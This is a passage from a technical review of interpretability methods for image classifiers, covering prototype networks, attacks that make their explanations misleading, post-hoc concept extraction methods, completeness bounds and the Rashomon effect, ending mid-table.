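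Baniecki and Biecek trained ProtoViT to classify the 200 bird species. They then searched a collection of car photographs for the part whose vector was most similar to each prototype, and stored that vector in the prototype's place. Finally, they refitted the last layer. They repeated the experiment five times with each of three encoders and report these average accuracies on birds:

| Encoder | Bird prototypes | Car prototypes |
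|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |

One of the altered networks identifies a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye matches a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. Another prototype matches the black wings of birds with the black doors of cars.

According to Baniecki and Biecek, the attack replaces the prototypes and adjusts the last layer but does not need to change the encoder. The encoder can keep extracting the features it learned from birds, because the attack only requires some part of a car to produce a similar vector. With CaiT, one network can therefore display bird parts and another car parts when their accuracy differs by 1.5 percentage points. Judging by their pictures, the networks would seem to share no concepts, even if their encoders were identical.

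The experiment shows that high accuracy is not evidence that the pictures show what the network responds to, but it doesn't establish that the usual pictures are as misleading as the car parts. Ordinary training offers some protection, because ProtoPNet and ProtoViT take each prototype from photographs of its own species. The replacements were also not exact equivalents, since DeiT-Tiny lost 6.7 points. This attack cannot affect PIP-Net, which has no projection stage, but Baniecki and Biecek also showed that tampering during training can keep PIP-Net's explanation from showing what caused a prediction.

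They think confirmation bias makes such errors hard to notice. Someone who sees two patches side by side, with a statement that they match, looks for a resemblance and usually finds one. For the same reason, they call their own reading of the black wings and black doors a biased approximation of what the model learned. They conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", and that prototypes can still serve as a visualisation tool, much like a post-hoc method. This conclusion goes further than the experiment requires. The stored vectors do determine the score, so the network remains self-explaining in that narrow sense, but the translation of those vectors into pictures fails.

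### Colour, shape or texture

A picture can also show the right patch without showing which of its visual properties the network responds to. In *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) tried to identify these properties by altering photographs and measuring the effect on a prototype's similarity. They made five versions of each photograph, changing the hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture. They distorted the shapes by shifting pixels along a wave and smoothed away the texture with a noise filter.

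For prototype $j$, photograph $k$ and characteristic $c$, the importance is the drop in similarity that the alteration causes:

$$\phi_{cjk} = s_j(\text{original } k) - s_j(\text{altered } k)$$

Both similarities come from the same cell of the grid. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average the drops over all training photographs, with the original similarities as weights:

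$$\Phi_{cj} = \frac{\sum_k s_j(k)\,\phi_{cjk}}{\sum_k s_j(k)}$$

The weights reduce the influence of photographs in which the prototype is absent. Suppose changing the hue lowers the similarity by 2 in a photograph that originally scored 4, but doesn't change it in one that scored 0.5. A plain average gives an importance of 1, while the weighted average gives about 1.8.

The scores are comparable only if the five alterations are equally strong, so Nauta and colleagues adjusted them until each moved the photographs' embeddings by the same average distance. They then applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes and 78.3% accuracy. Hue, shape and texture strongly influenced some prototypes and had little effect on others, while saturation and contrast had only a moderate influence overall.

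Several prototypes responded to features other than those their pictures suggest. For one that shows red webbed feet, hue mattered far more than shape, though a person might focus on the webbing. The photographs of other species that matched it best also contained red feet. Another shows a red eye but responded to birds with black eyes, because the network had learned the light and dark stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican look nearly alike to a person, but shape and contrast mattered most for one, texture for another, and hue for the other two. Similar pictures can therefore represent different concepts within a single network, so they are weak evidence that two networks share concepts.

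These are faults in the display, and adding the importance scores to the picture partly corrects them. Xu-Darme and colleagues observe that the scores do not depend on the highlighted patch being in the right place, because the alterations cover the whole photograph. However, each score covers only one of the five characteristics. Smoothing the texture can also soften outlines, and a prototype might respond to a colour only in combination with a shape. Nauta and colleagues leave such interactions to future work. They also report that scores from training and test photographs agree, but their very small p-values would normally indicate a difference. Their check against well-matching photographs is more persuasive, though they show it for only a few prototypes.

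### Matches that a person cannot see

If a prototype network works as it appears to, it should rate two patches as similar exactly when a person does. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested this requirement in both directions, using ProtoPNets trained with three different encoders on the bird photographs.

In one experiment they chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as the bird's head, and searched for faint noise that would move the match elsewhere. Let $O$ be the cells where the prototype originally matched, $T$ the target cells, and $s_i$ the similarity in cell $i$. The search maximised

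$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}s_i-\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{i\in O}s_i,$$

while changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. After 40 rounds of adjustment, the network matched the prototype of a head to the bird's stomach, in one case with a higher similarity than the real head had received. A person could not see the noise, and the network still classified the altered photographs correctly.

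A better heat map would not correct this error, because the noise had moved the similarity itself. But the noise was designed to do this, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary networks are also vulnerable to such noise. The result is therefore not evidence that a prototype network differs from its opaque counterpart. It does show that a small distance in the embedding does not guarantee a visible resemblance.

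Their other experiment used a flaw that could occur by accident in a collection assembled from several sources. They saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as strongly compressed JPEG files and left the other 100 species uncompressed. After training the network on these photographs, they took compressed test photographs that it classified correctly and gave it the uncompressed originals. The two versions look nearly the same to a person, but in the examples shown in the paper, the similarity to the strongest prototype dropped sharply. Accuracy also fell. The network had learned to use traces of compression, which the prototype pictures of a bird's head or wing did not reveal.

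This fault lies in the learned concept. An opaque counterpart trained on the same files might learn the same shortcut, and the two networks would then share a concept that neither kind of picture makes obvious. Hoffmann and colleagues found that training on varied or deliberately altered photographs made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. Such training changes the encoder, so the repaired network may not use the same concepts as the original.

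In the PIP-Net paper, Nauta and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of similarity differ mainly because earlier designs relied on class labels. PIP-Net's pretraining is meant to correct this reliance.

### Object parts or low-level characteristics

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, compared ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net with 22 measures on four sets of photographs. All three networks used a ResNet-50 encoder and a 7 by 7 grid. They wanted to find out whether the networks keep the properties their designers reported when training conditions are less favourable.

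One group of tests slightly increased the brightness, contrast and saturation of the whole photograph, shifted its hue a little, and added mild noise, compression and blur. A wing detector should hardly react to these changes. They disturbed ProtoPNet's similarities and best-matching positions more easily than PIP-Net's. Other tests measured the distances between a photograph's prototypes in the embedding and on the grid. ProtoPNet's prototypes were close together, which suggests that its cells contained much the same information rather than distinct parts. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that its prototypes mainly captured low-level image characteristics, such as general shape and colour, rather than the intended object parts.

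PIP-Net did better on most of these tests, as the hypothesis behind it would predict, and it was also the most accurate, with 74.0% on birds compared with 70.2% for ProtoPNet. Its advantage under mild image changes comes partly from its training, which rewards the network for ignoring such changes. The bird photographs also carry labels for the positions of individual parts, so Schlinge and colleagues could test the prototypes more directly by recording which parts fell inside each one's highlighted box across the test photographs. Consistency was low for all three networks, and PIP-Net was only slightly ahead. A prototype might seem to represent one thing in a single photograph, but it usually covered several parts across the whole set.

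This conclusion may not apply to better-trained versions of these networks, which might have cleaner prototypes. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5–10% below their originally reported accuracies on birds and cars, which Schlinge and colleagues attribute mostly to shorter feature vectors. PIP-Net scored 8% below its reported accuracy, probably because its original version uses a finer grid of 28 by 28 cells. Sensitivity to noise or blur is also indirect evidence, since a network that detects wings could do so less reliably in a blurred photograph.

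In the same study, Schlinge and colleagues tested how complete the PRP pictures are by drawing a box around the highlighted pixels, adding noise everywhere outside it, and measuring how much the similarities changed. The changes should have been small if PRP had found all the relevant pixels. PRP was most complete for PIP-Net, whose prototypes were the most distinct, while ProtoPNet's prototypes also depended on wider regions that PRP did not fully capture. PRP therefore improves on the enlarged map, but when the learned features overlap, a compact picture still leaves out some relevant pixels, even if the method traces the computation correctly.

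Automatic measures cannot establish whether people recognise what they see. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, designed a study to test this with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. It separates three requirements for an interpretable prototype network: a person should understand the prototype, see its resemblance to the matching region, and be able to follow the resulting decision. The study covers six prototype networks, including ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, TesNet and ProtoPool, on birds, cars and a selection of cats, dogs and related animals. For comparison it includes ACE, which cuts photographs into segments, runs them through a trained classifier and clusters the resulting vectors into concepts.

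In the test of the prototypes themselves, each worker saw pairs of patches from different methods and chose the more interpretable one. Each task had ten pairs, including two with known answers to catch careless workers. Comparing two patches avoids the problem that people use numerical rating scales differently. Davoodi and colleagues also replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with outlines around the areas where activation exceeded 70%. In one of their examples, the network's heat map lies on the background, but the rectangle around it includes part of the object, so a person who saw only the rectangle would naturally assume the object mattered.

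The outlines still come from heat maps, so they don't solve the receptive field problem. The instructions also defined a good patch as one that contains only identifying parts of the subject. Under this rule, workers could prefer a wrongly placed picture of a wing to an accurate picture of a background cue. The test measures whether people find the display understandable, which is necessary for a useful explanation, but it cannot establish that the network responds to what they see.

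### When the displayed matches do not settle the answer

An explanation can also mislead by showing too few matches. In Schlinge and colleagues' ProtoPNet, an average of 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes reached at least a tenth of the strongest similarity in a bird photograph. Only a small fraction of these affect any one species' score, but an explanation usually shows just the few strongest matches.

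Suppose the three displayed matches give clay-colored sparrow 11 points and seven weaker ones add 5, so it beats Brewer's sparrow by 16 to 14. In another photograph, the same three matches again give 11 points, but the other seven add only 2. If Brewer's sparrow still gets 14, it wins by 14 to 13. The explanation for clay-colored sparrow would fit both photographs, although the network gives different answers.

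Abductive latent explanations, proposed in 2026, address this gap with a formal guarantee. Each explanation is a set of conditions on the embedding, and every embedding that meets them gets the same classification. In the example, at least 16 points for clay-colored sparrow and at most 14 for every other species would be enough. Conditions on individual matches can establish these limits, but a guarantee against 199 rival species may need many more conditions than a person would want to read.

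The guarantee covers the step from the embedding to the answer. It does not show which pixels produced the vectors, or whether colour, shape or compression made those vectors similar to a prototype. Finding this out still requires tests such as deleting pixels and altering photographs.

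## How concepts are extracted from a network left unchanged

A prototype network learns its concepts while its encoder is still changing. Post-hoc extraction starts after training, with a finished classifier and the feature vectors its encoder produces for a set of photographs. Patterns found in those vectors come from the unchanged network, but many lists of patterns can reproduce the same classifier scores, and a list that does so may not show what the network relies on.

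### How much of the network each method alters

TCAV, ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders analyse the activations of a frozen network and produce a separate description of it. Other methods keep the encoder and rewrite the head as an equivalent calculation. Every class score stays the same, but it is now a sum over parts that a person can inspect.

A larger change keeps the encoder frozen but replaces the head. The features stay the same, but the new head can weigh them differently, so some classifications may change. KMEx, the nearest-prototype method of Gautam and others, works this way. Full retraining, as in ProtoPNet, also changes the encoder.

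A description made without changing the network may include patterns the network never uses. A new head does use its concepts, but the original head may not have.

### From activations to a list of concepts

Most extraction methods follow the same four steps. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) describes many of these methods in a common notation. The researcher first collects activations by running photographs through the encoder. A hundred photographs of clay-colored sparrows, each with a grid of 49 cells, give 4,900 feature vectors, which form the rows of a matrix $F$.

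The next step is to factorise this matrix, which means approximating it by the product of two smaller ones:

$$F \approx EP$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $P$ is a concept vector, and $E$ records how strongly each concept is present in each cell. With three concepts, three strengths replace the hundreds of numbers in a cell's feature vector. To interpret a concept, the researcher looks at the patches where it is strongest and, if possible, names it.

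The last step estimates how much each concept matters to a class score. Insertion measures how the score changes when one concept is added to an empty representation, and occlusion measures how it changes when one concept is removed from the full representation. Gradient-times-input multiplies a concept's strength by the rate at which the score changes as that strength changes.

The methods differ mainly in how they factorise. ACE clusters the vectors of image segments, so each segment belongs to one concept. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative entries in $E$ or $P$. Several concepts can therefore be present in one place, but none can cancel another. CRAFT can also repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer to break a concept into finer ones. ICE, a close relative of CRAFT, calculates a concept's contribution as its average strength in the photograph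 multiplied by $p \cdot v$, where $p$ is the concept vector and $v$ is the weight vector of the class.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild each feature vector $x$ from a list of concept strengths $e$:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(W_E(x-b)+c), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D\, e + b$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The matrices $W_E$ and $W_D$ and the offsets $b$ and $c$ are learned by lowering the loss

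$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j e_j,$$

which penalises both poor reconstruction and high strengths. The penalty leaves only a few concepts active at a time, so the list can contain many more concepts than the feature vector has numbers. This suits networks that pack many features into few units, and researchers use the method on language models as well as image classifiers.

In TCAV, the user supplies the concept, so no factorisation is needed. To test for wing bars, the user collects photographs with and without them, and a linear probe finds the direction $w$ in the embedding that separates the two groups. TCAV then measures how quickly the class score rises as the features move along $w$. If the layer feeds directly into an averaging, linear head, that rate depends only on $w \cdot v$ and is the same for every photograph. At an earlier layer, the rate can vary between photographs.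 TCAV can test only concepts that someone thought to collect examples of, whereas factorisation can find unexpected patterns, which a person must then interpret.

### Splitting a class vector into parts

Because a factorisation only approximates the features, its concepts usually reproduce the class scores only roughly. Tan and colleagues avoid this by splitting the head's own weights. For each class, they write the weight vector $v$ as a sum of $k$ part vectors:

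$$v = \tilde{p}_1 + \tilde{p}_2 + \dots + \tilde{p}_k$$

The head's score is the average of $x_i \cdot v$ over the grid, so it equals the sum of $k$ such averages, one for each part. The values $x_i \cdot \tilde{p}_j$ also give a heat map of part $j$.

To find the parts, they first apply NMF to the features of training photographs from one class:

$$\min_{E,\,P\,\ge\,0} \lVert F - EP\rVert^2$$

On the bird photographs, three parts usually corresponded to the head, belly and wing. Five parts added the legs and breast, and ten included the throat and tail.

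These vectors describe what the photographs contain, which isn't necessarily what the head uses to tell one class from another. The second step therefore scales them to fit $v$ as closely as possible:

$$\min_{\alpha} \Big\lVert v - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j p_j \Big\rVert^2$$

With a ResNet-34 encoder, $v$ has 512 numbers, and three vectors can rarely combine to match it exactly. What is left over is the residual:

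$$R = v - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j p_j$$

The third step divides the residual among the parts, so that $R = r_1 + \dots + r_k$ and each finished part is $\tilde{p}_j = \alpha_j p_j + r_j$. The finished parts now add up to $v$ exactly. Since there are infinitely many ways to divide $R$, Tan and colleagues look for one in which each share produces a heat map similar to that of its original part:

$$\min_{r_1,\dots,r_k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \big\lVert \text{Norm}(F p_j) - \text{Norm}(F r_j)\big\rVert^2$$

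Norm puts the two maps on a common scale, because people read a heat map by its relative brightness. The wing part should therefore still highlight the wing after receiving its share of the residual.

A small invented example shows what the residual can contain. Suppose the feature vectors have three numbers, and NMF finds a head part (1, 0, 1) and a wing part (0, 1, 0) for the clay-colored sparrow. The class vector is (3, 2, −1). The best scales are 1 for the head and 2 for the wing, which give (1, 2, 1) and leave a residual of (2, 0, −2). The scores for clay-colored sparrow in two photographs are:

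| Photograph | Average features | Scaled parts | Residual | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow | (3, 1, 1) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Brewer's sparrow | (1, 1, 3) | 6 | −4 | 2 |

The head and wing parts give both birds 6 points, so the residual accounts for the whole difference between them. If half of the residual goes to each part, the finished head part is (2, 0, 0) and the finished wing part is (1, 2, −1). In the explanation, the head then contributes 6 points in one photograph and 2 in the other, and the wing contributes 4 and 0. These contributions add up correctly, but the difference comes from a pattern that was in neither of the original parts.

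This follows from fitting the scales by least squares, which leaves a residual orthogonal to every original part. The residual therefore responds only to features that those parts don't describe.

Tan and colleagues measured the residual's effect on accuracy on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. With three parts per class on ResNet-34, the scaled parts alone reached 16.4% accuracy, and adding the residual restored the network's original 75.1%. Ten parts per class reached only 28.4% without the residual. The gap was smaller for a vision transformer, where three parts gave 50.8% without the residual and 76.3% with it. The low accuracies without the residual may partly reflect the fitting, since the scales were chosen to match $v$ and not to maximise accuracy. Even so, on ResNet-34 most of the ability to tell classes apart came from the residual, which was added after NMF had found the parts.

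The method preserves accuracy by construction, so the final accuracy is not evidence that the named parts drive the decision. Any three vectors that add up to $v$, including random ones, would also give 75.1%. For the vision transformer, the guarantee of preserved accuracy applies to a variant whose head averages the features of all patches. The usual version, whose head uses a special summary vector, reaches 80.7%.

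Tan and colleagues also intervened on a part in one example, a picture of an oboe that the network had misclassified. One of the parts supporting the wrong answer resembled a long, thin pipe, and setting that part's contribution to zero corrected the answer. This shows that the contribution mattered, but the contribution includes the part's share of the residual, so the pipe shape may not have been responsible.

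Tan and colleagues' method accounts for the whole score at the level of the grid, because the score is an average that includes every cell's value, and the cells' contributions add up to it. In ProtoPNet, a heat map can highlight several cells that resemble a prototype, even though max pooling discards all but the best match.

### Consistency and stability

Tan and colleagues compare their parts with trained prototypes on two scores introduced by Huang and others in 2023. *Consistency* is the percentage of prototypes that highlight the same labelled body part, such as the head, across different photographs. *Stability* is the percentage that still highlight the same part after noise is added. On the bird photographs, the results were (consistency / stability, higher is better):

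| Encoder | ProtoPNet | TesNet | Post-hoc parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 15.1 / 53.8 | 53.3 / 65.4 | 62.3 / 79.5 |
| ResNet-152 | 28.3 / 56.7 | 48.6 / 60.0 | 60.0 / 76.0 |
| VGG-19 | 31.6 / 60.4 | 46.8 / 58.2 | 49.7 / 56.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.9 / 58.9 | 63.1 / 66.1 | 65.2 / 82.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 21.2 / 58.2 | 62.2 / 67.5 | 60.0 / 80.7 |

With ResNet-34, the post-hoc parts scored far above ProtoPNet but much less far above TesNet, whose losses keep its concept vectors apart. With DenseNet-161, TesNet was more consistent than the post-hoc parts. With VGG-19, four trained prototype networks were more stable than the post-hoc parts, and ProtoPool was the most stable at 62.7. Tan and colleagues report a 3.8-point lead in consistency with DenseNet-121, but the lead over TesNet in the same comparison is only 2.1 points.

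Accuracy doesn't explain these differences, since with ResNet-34 the ordinary network scored 82.3% and TesNet 82.8%. Ordinary training can therefore produce features from which NMF recovers parts that reliably land on the same place, even though the network wasn't trained to have such parts.

However, both scores measure only where a part's map is brightest, and these enlarged maps can miss the relevant pixels, as ProtoPNet's do. A part could also highlight the head in every photograph yet contribute almost nothing to the class score.

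### Changing the channels without changing the scores

Tan and colleagues find separate parts for each class. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2025), in *EPIC*, instead rewrite the head for all classes at once, using concepts that the classes share. Their method, also called EPIC, multiplies every feature vector by a square matrix $U$ and multiplies the head's weight matrix $A$ by the inverse of $U$. The two changes cancel:

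$$A U^{-1}\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} U x_i\right) = A\left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{i=1}^{49} x_i\right)$$

Any invertible $U$ leaves every score unchanged. The purpose of $U$ is to make the channels (the numbers in a feature vector) easier to interpret. In the earlier toy network, whose two units held $h+w$ and $h-w$, a suitable $U$ would recover the head pattern $h$ and the wing bars $w$.

EPIC chooses $U$ by a measure called purity. For channel $k$, it finds the cell where that channel is strongest, takes the cell's whole vector $p$, and calculates

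$$\text{purity} = \frac{p_k}{\lVert p \rVert}.$$

For the vector (3, 4), the purity of the first channel is 0.6. If $U$ rotates the vector to (5, 0), the purity becomes 1 because the second channel is now 0.

Training changes only $U$, adjusting it to increase each channel's purity in the training photographs that activate that channel most. Training starts with 100 photographs per channel, selects new ones every two epochs (passes through the data), and gradually reduces their number to five. Those five become the channel's prototypes. To explain a classification, EPIC shows the channels that contributed most to the winning class.

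With ResNet-50, accuracy on ImageNet was 80.8% before and after the rewriting. As with Tan and colleagues' parts, this confirms that the algebra is correct but does not show that the interpretation is. EPIC also sets negative channel values to zero when it ranks contributions, so the contributions it displays may not add up to the score. Purity does not guarantee a single visual concept either, since a channel can be the only active one in a cell and still respond to a mixture of colour and texture.

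Borycki and colleagues tested whether the explanations helped people judge the network, with 60 participants for each set of photographs. On birds, participants recognised 61.1% of the correct classifications as correct, but only 29.4% of the wrong ones as wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 63.7% and 44.7%. The explanations made wrong answers look convincing, a problem earlier studies also found with other methods. In a separate test, participants saw explanations for the two highest-scoring classes and had to pick the one the network had chosen. They were right 55% of the time on birds and 56.8% on ImageNet, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

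EPIC needs photographs to illustrate its channels, which can be a problem if the training data are private. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) replaces the photographs with pictures from FLUX.1-schnell, a text-to-image model. ProDG restricts $U$ to orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the feature vectors without changing their lengths. The inverse of such a matrix is its transpose, so the scores again stay the same.

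ProDG first generates pictures from the class names and assigns each channel the name whose pictures give it the highest purity. It then alternately adjusts $U$ and the numerical form of each text prompt to increase purity. One penalty keeps the prompts close to the original class names, and another encourages variety among each channel's pictures.

Participants in the ProDG study reached 73% accuracy on ImageNet when choosing between explanations, which the paper compares with 57% for EPIC. ProDG's task should have been easier, however, because its participants chose between an explanation based on strongly activated classes and one based on random classes, while EPIC's participants had to distinguish the network's two leading classes.

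The generated pictures also introduce a new source of error. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may fail to draw a concept outside its training data, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. A generator that draws complete, plausible birds could also add details that don't affect the channel. The pictures start from class names, so they may suit the class even when the channel responds to something less obvious.

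### Training a new head on the network's own concepts

InfoDisent keeps a pretrained encoder but modifies the head, so its scores may not match the original network's. In the EPIC paper's comparison on ImageNet, InfoDisent with ResNet-50 was 67.8% accurate, compared with 80.8% for the original network. With ConvNeXt-L, a larger encoder, accuracy fell by only 1.6 points, and on birds with ResNet-34 it rose by 2.3 points. A change in accuracy in either direction means that the two networks sometimes give different answers.

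A concept bottleneck model makes the replacement more explicit. It predicts a list of named concepts, then computes the class from those predictions alone. Designers often choose the list in advance, from expert knowledge or by asking a language model, and some of the concepts may be useless to the network or impossible for it to learn. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) take the list from the network itself in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*.

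One method trains a sparse autoencoder on the frozen encoder's features and removes concepts that are rarely active. For each remaining concept, GPT-4.1 is given ten pictures that activate the concept strongly and ten that don't, and proposes a name. A multimodal language model then labels whether the concept appears in each of up to 1,000 pictures. The method uses these labels to train a new layer that predicts the concepts, then trains a linear head with few non-zero weights to classify pictures from those predictions.

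The new layer therefore learns what the language model recognises under each name, which may differ from what activated the autoencoder. De Santis and colleagues regard a name as only a hypothesis about the autoencoder's concept, so they deliberately avoid using the autoencoder's activation strengths directly as the bottleneck. This makes the names more reliable in the new classifier but weakens the claim that the original network used the same concepts.

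A bottleneck can also pass on information that its concept names don't describe. A predictor called "striped wing" might give slightly higher values to one striped species than to another, and the head could use that difference. De Santis and colleagues cite evidence that concept bottlenecks can reach similar accuracy when random words replace the concept names. They limit this leakage by restricting how many concepts contribute to each decision, and they report higher accuracy than earlier concept bottlenecks under the same restriction.

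### What the concepts leave out

The most direct objection to extraction is that it leaves a residual. If three named parts reproduce only 16.4% accuracy, studying them teaches a person little about how the network separates the classes. Dividing the residual among the parts hides this gap without explaining it. Extracting more parts reduces the gap but gives the reader a longer list.

Sparse autoencoders leave residuals too. De Santis and colleagues measure what the reconstruction preserves by feeding it back into the original network and recording the classification loss:

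$$\text{recovered} = 1 - \frac{L(\hat{x})-L(x)}{L(0)-L(x)}$$

Here $L(x)$ is the loss with the original features, $L(\hat{x})$ with the reconstructed ones, and $L(0)$ with all features set to zero. If these losses were 1, 1.6 and 7, the autoencoder would recover 90% of the performance. De Santis and colleagues remove rarely active concepts only if the recovered share falls by no more than about 1%.

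The framework of Kůr and colleagues turns such checks into general guarantees. It compares three errors, each calculated as a root mean square over a set of inputs. The reconstruction error (RE) is the distance between the original features and those rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error (FE) is the difference between the original scores and the scores computed from the rebuilt features. The model completeness error (MCE) is the smallest difference that any head could achieve using only the concept strengths. The errors satisfy

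$$\text{MCE} \le \text{FE} \le L_g \cdot \text{RE},$$

where $L_g$ is the most by which the original head can magnify a change in the features. For a single class score and a linear head, $L_g$ is the length of $v$. The inequality on the left holds because the original head, applied to the rebuilt features, is one of the heads that MCE allows. If $v$ has length 2 and the reconstruction error is 0.5, the scores differ by at most 1 on average, in the root-mean-square sense.

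Kůr and colleagues tested these bounds on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using five types of autoencoder and between 5 and 50 concepts. All the bounds held, but they were loose. Just before the final layer, the fidelity error was about a quarter of what the reconstruction error allowed, because most of the reconstruction error lay in directions that had little effect on the head's output. Training new heads on the concept strengths reduced the fidelity error by at most about 9%. This suggests that the original head was already using the concepts nearly as well as possible and that the remaining error came mainly from information the concepts had lost, although other types of head might do better than those tried.

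If the decoder and the head are both linear (apart from a constant), the concepts' contributions are guaranteed to add up exactly to the score computed from the rebuilt features. Any difference between that score and the original is then the fidelity error. With a nonlinear decoder, the corresponding bound was 100 to 1,000 times larger than the actual error, too loose to be useful.

These guarantees let researchers report how much a list of concepts leaves out, which answers part of the objection. They cover averages, so the average error can be small even when errors on rare inputs are large. They also don't show whether the concepts are meaningful. EPIC's channels reconstruct the features perfectly because $U$ is invertible, but the network's original channels, or channels produced by a random invertible matrix, would do the same. All of these sets are complete, but only some are likely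 to be understandable. Kůr and colleagues accept that the meaning of the concepts needs separate evaluation.

### When methods disagree

Two researchers can extract different concepts from the same frozen network. ACE's clusters, NMF's parts and EPIC's channels satisfy different constraints, and even two sparse autoencoders can learn different concepts if they start from different random values. EPIC and ProDG both maximise purity, but EPIC uses photographs and ProDG uses generated pictures, so they need not find the same $U$. Both leave every score unchanged, so we can't use accuracy to choose between them.

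Two extractions from one network can disagree without either being wrong, because the same features can be written in several coordinate systems, as the units $h$ and $w$ or $h+w$ and $h-w$ showed. A difference between a prototype network's concepts and those extracted from its opaque counterpart could therefore come from the extraction method. A fair comparison has to show that this difference is larger than the difference between two extractions from a single network.

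Methods can also agree on the concepts but disagree about their importance. For example, the eye stripe and wing bars each raise a score by 1 alone and by 3 together. Insertion gives each mark 1 point, for a total of 2. Occlusion gives each mark 2 points, for a total of 4, because removing either lowers the score from 3 to 1. Neither total equals 3 because insertion leaves out the interaction and occlusion counts it twice. Kůr and colleagues prove that insertion, occlusion and gradient-times-input agree exactly when the decoder and head are linear, so this disagreement can't arise at the final layer of an ordinary classifier. It can arise when researchers extract concepts from an earlier layer, because later layers can combine those concepts nonlinearly.

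When a user supplies the concept, as in TCAV, the direction found also depends on which photographs are chosen to represent the concept and which to represent its absence. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) discarded 27 of the 170 concepts in a widely used labelled collection because their labels were unreliable.

### A planted shortcut

A stronger test is to give a network a known reason for its answers and check whether the explanations reflect it. Tokas and colleagues did this with photographs of celebrity faces (CelebA) and everyday scenes (COCO-Stuff). They added a solid-coloured block at a fixed position in some training pictures, with a different colour for each class, so a network could classify those pictures by the block's colour alone. They trained eleven classifiers, with the share of training pictures containing the block rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%.

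As the share rose, the classifiers relied more on the block and did worse on clean pictures, so they should have relied less on real concepts such as hair colour or eyeglasses. For each classifier, Tokas and colleagues averaged the size of the scores that a method gave to a fixed list of real concepts. They then correlated these averages with the classifiers' performance on clean pictures. A good method should give a correlation close to 1.

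They tested TCAV and post-hoc concept bottlenecks, which imitate the network's predictions with a second model built on named concepts and treat that model's weights as explanations. They also tested their own method, Hide and Seek. It uses a model trained on pictures and text to find 50 pictures that best show a concept and to locate the concept in each one. It then covers that region and records how much the classifier's predicted probability changes. These are the correlations:

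| Method | Faces | Everyday scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Hide and Seek | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| TCAV | 0.27 | −0.42 |
| Concept bottleneck, ResNet-18 concepts | −0.84 | −0.28 |
| Concept bottleneck, CLIP concepts | 0.71 | −0.62 |
| Concept bottleneck, SigLIP concepts | 0.66 | −0.63 |

Neither of TCAV's correlations was statistically significant. The concept bottlenecks based on CLIP and SigLIP, two models that match pictures with text, tracked the shortcut on faces but moved in the wrong direction on everyday scenes. Someone relying on these methods could have concluded that a network still used real concepts when it had largely stopped using them.

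The design probably favours Hide and Seek somewhat. Hide and Seek's scores are changes in probability, which have the same scale for every classifier, whereas the weights of separately fitted concept bottlenecks may not be comparable. One bottleneck produced very large weights for the face classifier trained with the block in every picture. Hide and Seek can't test a concept that has no location, such as the lighting of a scene.

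None of the methods had the coloured block on its list of concepts, so the experiment tested whether scores for the wrong explanations fell, not whether a method could find the right one. ACE, CRAFT or a sparse autoencoder might find the block without having it listed in advance, because the block recurs in the training pictures and affects the features. Tokas and colleagues did not test these methods, or the rewritten heads of Tan and colleagues and of EPIC. Their result counts most against methods that start with a list of human concepts and don't involve changing the picture to test whether the network uses them.

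## Why equal accuracy leaves the concepts open, and how to compare them

Two extraction methods can produce different concepts from one frozen network. Comparing a prototype network with its opaque counterpart adds another source of variation, because training on the same labelled photographs can produce many networks that are about equally accurate, and even two ordinary networks of the same design may use different concepts. The comparison therefore has to separate the effect of the prototype layer from the differences that would appear between any two trained networks.

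### Many models with the same score

The statistician Leo Breiman described this variety in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, define the Rashomon set as

$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}.$$

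Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models under consideration, $L(f)$ is the loss of model $f$ on data held out from training, $L^*$ is the lowest loss in the class, and $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. If the loss is the share of wrong answers, a tolerance of 0.01 admits every model whose accuracy is within one percentage point of the best.

A dataset of four pictures shows how different rules can belong to the same set. The task is to answer "yes" or "no", and the last row is a new picture outside the dataset:

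| Picture | Correct answer | Colour rule: red means yes | Shape rule: circle means yes | Size rule: large means yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large red circle | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Small red circle | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Small blue square | no | no | no | no |
| Small blue square, tilted | no | no | no | no |
| New: small red square | – | yes | no | no |

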